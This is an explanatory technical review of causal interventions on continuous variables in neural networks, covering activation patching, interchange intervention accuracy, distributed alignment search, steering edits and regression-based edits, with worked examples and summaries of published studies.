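# Causal interventions on continuous variables in neural networks

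## What does it mean to intervene on a continuous variable in a network?

A causal intervention on a neural network is an experiment in which a researcher changes a quantity inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the researcher has evidence that the network uses that quantity. These experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. Researchers designed most of them for variables with a few possible values, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A continuous variable, such as a speed, a price, or the strength of a storm inside a weather model, can take any value in a range. The experiment still works for these variables, but it requires more decisions, and its result is a curve instead of a yes or no.

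### Activation patching

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token position. An *activation* is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

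A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of the input from an activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) presents a simple network in which a probe recovers information that has no causal role in the output.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on a second, similar input, replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute from there. The first input is called the *source* and the second the *base*, though Heimersheim and Nanda call the second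 the destination.

*PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, gives a typical example. The model completes the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the base prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere. Because both prompts are English sentences about a famous building, the patch cannot locate where the network processes English or buildings in general. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher used.

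### Causal models and interchange interventions

A shift towards "Paris" shows that an activation affects the output. To learn what the activation represents, the researcher needs an explicit hypothesis, called a *causal model*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant.

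In an *interchange intervention*, the constant comes from a source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the output for the base input when the chosen variables are set to the values they would have under the source input. The researcher first intervenes on the causal model to calculate a prediction, which *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the counterfactual label. The researcher then patches the part of the network's activation that supposedly holds the variable and compares the network's output with the prediction.

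Take a network that receives three numbers a, b and c and returns (a + b) × c. The causal model has one intermediate variable:

V = a + b, output = V × c

Correct answers alone cannot confirm that the network computes V = a + b, because a network that computes a × c and b × c separately and adds them gives the same answers. The researcher therefore runs an interchange intervention. The base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 2, so V is 3 and the output is 6. The source input is a = 4, b = 3, c = 5, so V is 7 and the output is 35. Setting V to 7 in the base run leaves c at 2, so the causal model predicts 7 × 2 = 14.

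Neither input produces 14 on its own. The number appears when the later layers take the sum from one run and multiply it by the c of the other, which is the role the hypothesis gives to V. Other contents of the patched location would lead to other outputs:

| What the patch carries over from the source | Output of the altered base run |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | (1 + 2) × 2 = 6 |
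| a alone | (4 + 2) × 2 = 12 |
| b alone | (1 + 3) × 2 = 8 |
| c alone | (1 + 2) × 5 = 15 |
| V | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| V and c together, or the finished product | 7 × 5 = 35 |

An output of 35 reproduces the source's answer in full, but any patch that is large enough, or late enough in the network, will do that. This result shows that the information passed through the patched location, but leaves open whether V existed there as a separate quantity.

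The choice of pair also matters. If the source had c = 2, its own output would have been 14, and the researcher could not have distinguished transferring V from transferring everything. Even with a good pair, a location that carries a and b separately would also give (4 + 3) × 2 = 14. To rule this out, the researcher looks for a narrower patch that transfers only a, which would give 12 here and the corresponding values on other pairs. If the location holds only the sum, no such patch exists.

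The closest published parallel is in a 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, where the network adds three numbers and the variable is the sum of the first two. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Without the swap, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15.

### The usual score

One pair can give the right number by chance, so researchers test many pairs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base-source pairs for which the network's output after the patch equals the causal model's prediction. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

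For small discrete problems, a computer can calculate the score over every ordered pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues (2023) work through a task with four slots and three possible shapes in each, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the score to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it until it summed three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then tested whether it first adds two of them. To find where each candidate variable might be represented, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions in activation space. The three numbers were separate up to layer 4 of 12, and only the total remained by layer 11. In between, every partial sum scored below full accuracy. The sum of the first two numbers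 did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. The hypothesis that a location holds the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer because a patch of 256 dimensions was enough to carry the whole effect of the input, as with the 35 in the worked example.

So a network can solve a task perfectly without holding the intermediate variable a person would use. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, points out that a high intervention score supports the hypothesis on the pairs evaluated but does not by itself show that the causal model describes the network exactly.

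### When the variable has a range

A researcher can intervene on grammatical number only by switching it to the other value, such as from singular to plural. If a variable V can lie anywhere between 2 and 20, a value such as 3 has no opposite, so the researcher has to choose target values. The result is a *response curve*, which gives the output as a function of the value to which V is set. In the base run above, where c is 2, the causal model predicts the straight line 2V, which passes through 6 at V = 3 and 14 at V = 7.

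Values of V between those in the original pair also matter. Suppose a network detects only whether V exceeds 5, and returns 14 if it does and 6 if it does not. It matches the causal model on the original pair, but at V = 4 it returns 6 where the model predicts 8, and at V = 6 it returns 14 where the model predicts 12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the same objection to standard tests on language models. The models they study judge whether statements are true or false, and each statement is paired with one that has the opposite answer. The researchers move an internal quantity along the line between its values on the two statements, and call its position the dose, λ. At λ = +1 the quantity has its value on the original statement, at −1 it has its value on the partner, and at 0 it is midway between them. An ordinary patch uses only the dose −1. Ablation,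 which sets an activation to zero or to its average, gives a different dose, which the researcher did not choose.

A single dose cannot separate a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. With several doses, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution E of most of the later components they examined followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the component's baseline and γ its sensitivity to the dose. They fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1 and only then ran +½ and −½, which the lines predicted to within a median 9% of each component's range of response. They are careful about the reach of this. The extra doses show a smooth response without excluding other smooth curves, and beyond −1 the response levelled off, so they claim the line only between −1 and +1.

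Statisticians who study continuous treatments also have to choose target values. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) notes that such a treatment has no natural control level, so one can compare any two levels or take the derivative at one of them. Moving V from 3 to 7 raises the output by 8, moving it from 3 to 4 raises it by 2, and the derivative is 2 everywhere. These results all give an effect of 2 per unit of V because the relationship is linear. If it were nonlinear, the effect per unit would depend on the values chosen, and "the effect of V" would mean little without specifying them.

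*Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a statistics paper, explains the problems with splitting a continuous variable's range in two, as when V is "high" above 5 and "low" below. Making V high does not specify a value, since both 6 and 20 would count as high, and in the base run they should give 12 and 40. Even after the researcher fixes a rule for choosing among the high values, comparing high with low yields only one number, which doesn't show the shape of the curve.

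### Continuous inputs, variables and outputs

A network's inputs, internal variables and outputs can each be continuous or discrete. A language model's inputs are discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre. Its activations are vectors of real numbers, so any two have a midpoint, even if no prompt produces it. Whether the output is continuous depends on what the researcher records. The chosen word is discrete, but the scores the model assigns to "Paris" and "Rome" vary smoothly.

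A variable can be discrete even when the activations that encode it are continuous. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden units take real values, but a valid causal model needs only a binary variable indicating which input is larger. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) instead starts from the expectation that a language model represents a numeric property continuously, and tests whether larger edits to an activation produce larger changes in the answer.

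GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, has continuous inputs and outputs. It takes in fields such as wind and temperature and predicts the same kinds of fields for a later time. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a direction in its activations that is active around tropical cyclones. They re-ran the forecast of Hurricane Ida with that activity set to seven strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal level. The predicted storm grew steadily stronger as the activity increased, and at the highest level runaway growth made it physically unrealistic.

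The curve also depends on the base. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) amplified a GraphCast feature associated with convection and found that a factor of 2.5 reduced the forecast error most for Ida, but a factor of 1.5 did so for Typhoon Haishen. The V example shows that this can happen even when the network works exactly as hypothesised. The slope of the curve is c, so raising V from 3 to 7 adds 8 to the output when c is 2 and 20 when c is 5. Averaging the two runs gives a slope of 3.5, which is wrong for both. According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the effect that activation patching measures for one component also includes its interactions with the state of the other components. They advise using these interactions as a diagnostic, because attempts to remove them fail in predictable ways.

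### What a continuous variable leaves to decide

Patching can set a variable V only to values that some input produces, so if the available source inputs give only 3 and 7, it cannot set V to 5.5. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a more general operation, which replaces the activation with any target vector and can move the target along a path. The researcher still has to decide which vector represents 5.5.

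An edit can also produce an unrealistic activation, unlike any that natural inputs produce, and this may lead to effects like the runaway hurricane. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. The source itself may be implausible if it lies outside the support of the data, the region where inputs have non-negligible probability.

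Interchange intervention accuracy requires an exact match, so if the causal model predicts 14, an output of 13.6 counts as a failure, just as 35 would. The 2023 framework of Geiger and colleagues allows a measure of distance instead, but the experimenter has to choose the measure, how to combine the results, and how often each intervention should occur.

That last choice affects coverage, or how much of the range lies close to a value that the researcher tried. A computer can check all 6,561 pairs in a puzzle with shapes, but no list of experiments can include every value in an interval. A thousand interventions that set V between 3 and 7 may all agree with the causal model, but they don't test it at 15.

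## What do tests built on pairs of discrete tokens miss?

A test built on a pair of tokens compares a network's output at two values of a variable. If the variable is continuous, the test measures only two points on the response curve, which don't determine the rest of it.

### Two points and many curves

Suppose a variable v runs from 0 to 10, and a researcher is considering three hypotheses about how the output y depends on it:

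- a line, y = v
- a switch, y = 10 if v is at least 5 and otherwise 0
- a wave, y = v + 3 sin(πv/5)

Patching between inputs with v = 0 and v = 10 gives the same results under all three:

| v | Line | Switch | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

We can calculate the average slope from the pair, since the output rises by 10 over a range of 10, but every curve that starts at 0 and ends at 10 over that range has the same average slope. On the wave, raising v between about 3.4 and 6.6 lowers the output, the opposite of what we would infer from the pair.

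Testing a third value helps only if the hypotheses predict different results at that value. Testing v = 2 distinguishes all three hypotheses, while testing v = 5 shows only whether the switch hypothesis is correct, because the line and the wave predict the same result at v = 5.

### Scores that count only the top answer

Interchange intervention accuracy usually depends only on the network's most likely answer. Suppose an intervention should raise the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.95 but raises it only to 0.60. The top answer is "yes" either way, so the test counts as a success. But a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete reversal.

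*MIB* scores all but one of its tasks this way. The exception uses sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, and the network should continue with "Mary". The causal model predicts the difference between the scores that the network gives the two names, and the benchmark reports the squared error of this prediction. With DAS, the error was 2.20 for the variable that holds the position of the giver's name and 2.08 for the one that holds the name itself. Patching whole attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, gave larger errors of 2.45 and 2.82. This score measures the size of an error, but both variables are still binary, so scoring a continuous output does not by itself test a variable over a range of values.

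### Pairs fixed in advance

*MIB* supplies a fixed set of counterfactual inputs as sources for each input, on the grounds that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces "Mary" with a random name, the test measures whether the network prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from naming the right person.

In the benchmark's arithmetic task, the variable is the carry in a two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the patch should set the carry to 0 and change the answer from 42 to 32. Half of the sources are random. The other half keep the base's tens digits but change the carry, as 11 + 71 does for the base 17 + 75. The benchmark includes these because careless sampling can leave out the pairs that matter most.

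Pairs of discrete tokens suit a hypothesis about a carry, which is either 0 or 1. But the carry depends on the sum of the two units digits, which ranges from 0 to 18. The causal model treats 7 + 5 and 9 + 9 alike because both give a carry of 1. A single accuracy figure for all pairs does not show whether a network's errors cluster where the sum is close to 10.

Fixed pairs make methods comparable, and replacing tokens instead of adding noise ensures that each source activation is one that a real input produces. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, kept fixed pairs when they opened the benchmark to outside teams, and one team improved the scores for locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Better methods like these can locate a chosen variable more accurately, but they don't test more of its values.

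### Numerals as tokens

Two numbers that are close in value can be split into very different tokens for a language model. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied two model families that split numerals differently. Qwen3 mostly splits them character by character, while Olmo3 mainly uses groups of up to three digits, with the decimal point as a separate token.

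When numerals are split into characters, the number of tokens that differ between two inputs doesn't reliably indicate how far apart their values are. For example, 1.000 and 9.000 differ in only one token, but their values differ by 8. The values of 9.999 and 10.000 differ by only 0.001, even though the numerals share no digits and one is a token longer.

Patching is harder when numerals span several tokens. If the base and source numerals differ in length, the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. In early layers, the activation at a digit's position may also represent only that digit, so patching the first digit of 8.20 into a run on 3.50 could make the model behave as if the input were 8.50, a value that neither input contains.

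*MIB* suggests that tokenisation is also the likely reason for a gap in the carry results. DAS reached 65% accuracy in the best layer of Llama-3.1, which gives a two-digit number a single token, but only 35% in Gemma-2, which splits it into digits. *MIB* describes the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance. Tokenisation does not always have this effect, since Sasaki and colleagues found the same main patterns in Qwen3 and Olmo3.

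### A range of prices and yes-or-no variables

Inputs that vary over a range can still lead to a test of two-valued variables, as in an early application of DAS to a large language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each prompt gave an item's price with a lower and an upper bound, and told the model to say yes only if the price lay between them. The researchers drew prices uniformly from 0.00 to 9.99. They kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart because the model made errors when the gap was smaller or larger. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

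They compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. To find the variables, they developed Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions a variable occupies. They applied it in seven layers, at the tokens from the first digit of the price onwards. The baseline in this table uses random directions instead of learned ones:

| Variable in the causal model | Best accuracy | Baseline |
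|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound, and is it below the upper? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Both bounds, held as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first hypothesis also held when the bounds changed. Directions learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 gave an accuracy of 94%, and the same directions gave 95% with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. To check the method, Wu and colleagues applied it to an untrained network of the same design. Accuracy there reached at most 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer, and fell to zero in every robustness check.

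Suppose the bounds are 3.00 and 8.00 in both prompts and the base price is 2.00, so the answer is no. A source price of 5.00 sets "above the lower bound" to true, and the causal model then predicts yes because 2.00 is also below the upper bound. A source price of 9.50 leads to the same prediction, because the intervention transfers only the result of the comparison and not the price's magnitude. Transferring the price itself would give no, since 9.50 is above the upper bound. Pairs like this one distinguish the comparison from the raw price, so the high score is good evidence that Alpaca computes something close to the comparison.

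Source prices of 3.10 and 7.90 lead to the same prediction as 5.00. The hypothesis therefore implies that the response is flat above the bound and switches exactly at it. Accuracy averaged over all pairs does not show whether the switch is sharp or whether errors cluster near the bound, at prices such as 2.95 and 3.05. It also does not show how Alpaca represents the price before the comparison.

The midpoint is a continuous variable, and its low score is evidence that the network does not represent it. However, a yes-or-no output tests a midpoint only coarsely, because changing the midpoint often leaves the answer unchanged. For the same reason, random directions already score about 0.60. Wu and colleagues also caution that failing to find a variable does not prove it is absent, because the method could miss one that the network represents in a highly non-linear way.

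### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki and colleagues went further by using DAS to test variables that are themselves graded. They gave seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units, the answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, in base-10 logarithms. Their sum, the margin, is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. *MIB* drops pairs on which the model answers either prompt wrongly, which would remove many of these close comparisons.

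To find out which cues the models relied on, the researchers fitted linear regressions to each model's preference, measured as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers. This measure is graded, unlike the top answer. The table gives the share of variance that each set of cues explained for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths:

| Cues | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
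|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Exact number and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Signs of the two differences | 82% | 76% |
| Whether each difference exceeds certain thresholds | 84% | 75% |

In close comparisons, we can predict the model's preference far better from which number and which unit is larger than from how much larger they are. This suggests that the response to each difference is closer to a step function than to a linear one.

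The researchers then took the number difference from one source and the unit difference from another, and patched both into the base run at the last token of the second unit. Under the causal model, the first quantity is larger if the sum of the two differences is positive. Accuracy in the same network ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across four layers and three training runs of DAS, with chance at 0.5. Patching the two lengths on a common scale gave lower accuracy.

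So the model's activations fit a method that compares number with number and unit with unit better than one that converts both lengths to one scale. The intervention provides less evidence about how the model uses the size of each difference. When the unit difference is −2, number differences of 3 and 5 lead to the same prediction. When the two differences have the same sign, their sizes don't affect the prediction, and the accuracy figure combines these easy cases with those where the signs conflict.

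The causal model used with DAS also can't explain the errors, because its two exact differences add up to the margin and so it always gives the correct answer. The evidence for coarse cues, which do explain the errors, comes from regressions without interventions. Sasaki and colleagues say that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism. A direct test of magnitude would hold the unit difference at −2, set the number difference to several values on both sides of 2, and record the graded preference at each.

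### When two values are enough

Many hypotheses are about discrete variables. A carry is 0 or 1, and the correct choice in a four-option question has one of four positions. A modest set of pairs can include every value of such a variable, and asking for a response curve would be a mistake.

If Wu and colleagues are right, Alpaca's comparison with the lower bound is also discrete. But the claim that a network reduces a price to yes or no covers the whole range of prices. It implies that any two source prices above the bound have the same effect, which researchers can check only by varying the price on each side of the bound.

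No finite set of tests can single out one curve, but testing more than two values still narrows the possibilities, especially when the researcher can assume something about the curve. Suppose the output never falls as v rises. If it is 0 at v = 0 and 10 at v = 10, the output at v = 2 could be anything from 0 to 10. If a third test gives 5 at v = 5, the output at v = 2 must be between 0 and 5. The number of tests needed depends on how sharply the curve can bend.

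### Smooth responses between tokens

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that language models respond smoothly to inputs between tokens. The researchers fed six models points on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", where an embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. When the prompt asked whether the item was red, Llama 3's answer moved gradually from yes to no. If models respond this smoothly, it might seem possible to infer a good deal about the values between two tested ones.

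They repeated this with 50 pairs of objects and four questions per pair, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps. To measure smoothness, they divided the steepest slope by the total range of the output. If the position runs from 0 to 1, the line in the example above would score 1, the wave about 2.9, and the switch 40, because its whole change falls within one step. The output changed more sharply in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 than in the other models.

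However, a smooth curve need not be straight, as the wave shows. When the prompt asked for the item's most common colour, Llama 3 answered "green" for an input partway between apples and bananas, though it gave that answer for neither fruit. Gemma 1 and Mistral did the same, and Gemma 2 did so in part. A test that used only the two real tokens would have missed this.

A point between two embeddings doesn't have to correspond to an intermediate quantity. In another experiment, Marro and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of chosen tokens in the attention calculation, as if each token lasted for less time. With four "apple" tokens in the prompt, Llama 3's top answer changed in steps from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, while the probabilities shifted gradually.

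Numerals behaved differently. If reducing the weight on "37" in 24 + 37 = 61 simply made the number smaller, the first digit of the answer would fall from 6 through 5 and 4. If the model instead lost one digit of "37", the sum would become 24 + 3 = 27 or 24 + 7 = 31, and the first digit would jump to 2 or 3. In 79% of the cases that the models had answered correctly at full weight, the predictions fitted the second account, and no other digit was ever the top prediction. This figure overstates the contrast because some sums have no digits between the original first digit and those expected from losing a digit. In Llama 3, which represents a two-digit number as one token, the share was only 26%.

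### What binning fixes

A researcher can also divide the range into bins and test values from each. With five bins of width 2 and a test at each centre (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), the line, the switch and the wave all give different results. In the part of their study without interventions, Sasaki and colleagues sorted 5,000 comparisons into 18 bins by margin, with narrower bins near zero. This revealed the drop in accuracy that one overall figure would have hidden.

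Binning removes the restriction to two values, and it broadens a fixed set of pairs if someone writes new pairs for the empty bins. But it does not show what happens inside a bin. For example, the function y = v + 3 sin(πv) equals v at all five bin centres but gives 5.5 at v = 2.5. If the score counts only the top answer, it also misses graded errors in every bin. Binning does not change the tokens, so 9.999 and 10.000 remain very different inputs even when they share a bin.

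Using bins also requires choosing a scale. Sasaki and colleagues recovered the logarithmic margin from Qwen3-4B-Base's activations much more accurately than the plain difference between the two lengths. For that model, bins that each cover the same ratio, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, may be better than bins of equal width.

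## How is a continuous variable set to a chosen value?

To trace a response curve, a researcher has to turn a number, such as V = 5.5, into a change to an activation. This means choosing a direction in which to move the activation and a distance to move it. The common methods assume that the variable lies along a straight line in activation space, or in a flat subspace, such as a plane. The assumption can fail: *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in text-to-image models the middle levels of an attribute lie well off the line between its extremes. Where it holds, the methods differ in the values they can set:

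| Method | Values it can set |
|---|---|
| Patch the whole activation from a source | Only values that some source has |
| Swap a learned subspace (DAS) | Only values that some source has |
| Add a scaled difference of means | Any amount of change, but not in the variable's own units |
| Solve a fitted regression for the smallest edit | Any value the regression can predict |

### Swapping a learned subspace

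Patching a whole activation doesn't require the researcher to know how the network encodes V, but it is limited to values that some input produces, and it carries over everything else at that location. DAS narrows the patch to the part of the activation that holds the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to encode other variables. For one variable, the edited activation is

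h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

Here R rotates activation space. P₁ then keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps the others. The edit takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then rotates back. To set several variables at once, the researcher adds a term for each source.

Training finds the rotation R that minimises

Σ Loss(network's output on b after the swap from s, causal model's output on b with the variable set to its value under s)

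where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. The network's own weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues used cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, but any differentiable loss will do, so squared error would suit a continuous output. The researcher chooses how many coordinates the variable gets. In Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues learn this number too, by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source.

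Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting x₁ to its source value should make the answer true. Patching h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with the source's value and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is true.

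In this network we could also write 0.5 into the first coordinate, because we know that the coordinate equals x₁. DAS finds the subspace that holds a variable, but it does not normally identify which point in that subspace stands for a value such as 5.5. The researcher has to take the coordinates from a source input or separately fit a mapping from values to coordinates.

A swap can also succeed by moving the inputs to a variable, such as a and b, instead of the variable itself, such as their sum. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by training a second rotation inside the subspace they had found. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, this rotation almost perfectly split the subspace that seemed to represent the relation between two words into parts that represented each word's identity.

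DAS's accuracy on untrained networks stayed at chance when the networks were small but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large enough space contains some directions that work by accident. A swap can also combine coordinate values that never occur together naturally, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines.

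When a model writes a number digit by digit, an edit that changes only the next digit may leave part of the old number in place. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) splits a DAS edit into two components, one that directly affects the current digit and one that does not, and takes them from sources with different values. The second component still influenced the rest of the output in a way that depended on the value of its source.

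### Adding a scaled difference of means

A researcher can also compute a direction from two groups of inputs and add it to the activation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the standard version as

s = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it  
h′ = h + αs

where α controls the strength of the edit. For a continuous variable, the two groups could be inputs with high and low values.

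Although α can take any value, it is not in the variable's units. Suppose V averages 12 in the high group and 4 in the low group, and the activation changes in proportion to V. Then α = 0.5 raises V by 4, which takes an activation from 3 to 7 but another from 6 to 10. The same addition shifts every activation by the same amount and so sets no common value. To set one, the researcher has to subtract the activation's current position along the direction and write in a new one. If d is the direction scaled to length 1 and t the wanted position, the edit is

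h′ = h + (t − h·d)d

Researchers have used both kinds of edit. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) moves a model from one language towards another by adding up to 30 times the average displacement between them. As a control, it adds random vectors of the same length to check that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not only its size. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) chooses a target position along a direction and computes corrections that keep the activation near it from layer to layer. The researcher would still have to translate that position in activation space into a speed or a price.

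The target can instead be the behaviour itself. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this in models that control robots from images and instructions. At each step, its method measures the gap between a wanted quantity, such as twice the initial height, and the current one, then adjusts the edit to close the gap. This can reach a target without a known scale, but it is a weaker test of a hypothesis, because a right output doesn't confirm a prediction if the edit was adjusted until the output was right.

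An edit's effect on activations also differs from its effect on the output. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how strongly words such as "some" suggest "not all". When Cho pushed every item's activations equally in the direction of the "not all" reading, the items' order afterwards was almost uncorrelated with their order before in all four models. When the size of the push depended on a grade assigned to each item, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.39. But Cho measured the similarity between stored activations and never ran the edited ones through the rest of the model, so the experiment does not show that the model uses this direction.

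### Earlier edits of birth years and populations

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) is an early study of editing activations along directions for numeric properties. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, the researchers collected activations for 1,000 well-known people or places. They used partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions that vary with the target. Seven such directions explained 91% of the variance in the birth years that Llama 2 13B gave.

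In one experiment, researchers moved the model's activations for 100 other people or places along one direction at a time, in 80 steps. Without edits, the model gives 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Moving his activations along one birth-year direction produced answers from 1880 to 2012, and moving them along another produced answers from 1619 to 1941. Across the 100 cases, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

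A high rank correlation shows only that larger edits tend to give larger answers. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the correlation was 0.98, yet the first step up changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers jump to numbers common in the model's training data, such as the populations of China and the world.

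The edits also changed other properties. Birth-year edits shifted death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but in the smaller Llama 2 7B the average side effect was almost as strong as the intended effect (0.53 against 0.65). The researchers took the range of edit sizes from their data because they had no principled way to choose it. Their method could make a birth year later but could not set it to a chosen year such as 1950.

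### Solving for the smallest edit

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, calculate how far to move from a regression. Suppose a linear regression predicts the variable from the activation's coordinates z:

ŷ = β₀ + β·z

The researcher wants a change Δ that raises the prediction from ŷ to a target y*, so

β·Δ = y* − ŷ

Many changes satisfy this equation. We can split any of them into a part along β and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the change longer without affecting the prediction, so the shortest change has only the part along β. Writing it as Δ = kβ gives k|β|² = y* − ŷ, and therefore

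Δ = [(y* − ŷ) / |β|²] β

For example, let the coefficients be (3, 4), with no intercept, and the coordinates (0.2, 0.1). The prediction is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1. If the target is 2, the difference is 1, and the squared length of the coefficient vector is 9 + 16 = 25. The smallest change that reaches the target is 1 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16), which moves the coordinates to (0.32, 0.26). The new prediction is 0.96 + 1.04 = 2. Raising only the second coordinate by 0.25 would also give 2, but that change has length 0.25 instead of 0.2.

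Before fitting the regression, Zhou and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and they keep each vector's coordinates along the leading directions. They rescale these coordinates to have mean 0 and variance 1, fit the regression, compute the edit, and then reverse the rescaling and the PCA. They can also restrict the edit to a few coordinates, in which case the formula uses only those coordinates' coefficients.

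If a variable must lie between 0 and 1, a linear prediction could fall outside that range. To avoid this, the regression predicts g(y), where the link function g maps the interval onto the whole number line. The usual choice is the logit, ln(y/(1 − y)). The logit of 0.5 is 0 and the logit of 0.8 is 1.39, so the edit that takes y from 0.5 to 0.8 is 1.39β/|β|².

### Prediction and use can point in different directions

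After the edit, the regression predicts the target value exactly. This does not guarantee that the network behaves as if the variable had that value, because the network may use a different direction.

Suppose one coordinate is the variable f plus noise n, x₁ = f + n, and another is the same noise alone, x₂ = n. The best prediction of f is x₁ − x₂. The smallest edit that raises this prediction by 1 adds 0.5 to x₁ and subtracts 0.5 from x₂. If the later layers use only x₁, the output changes by half as much as it should.

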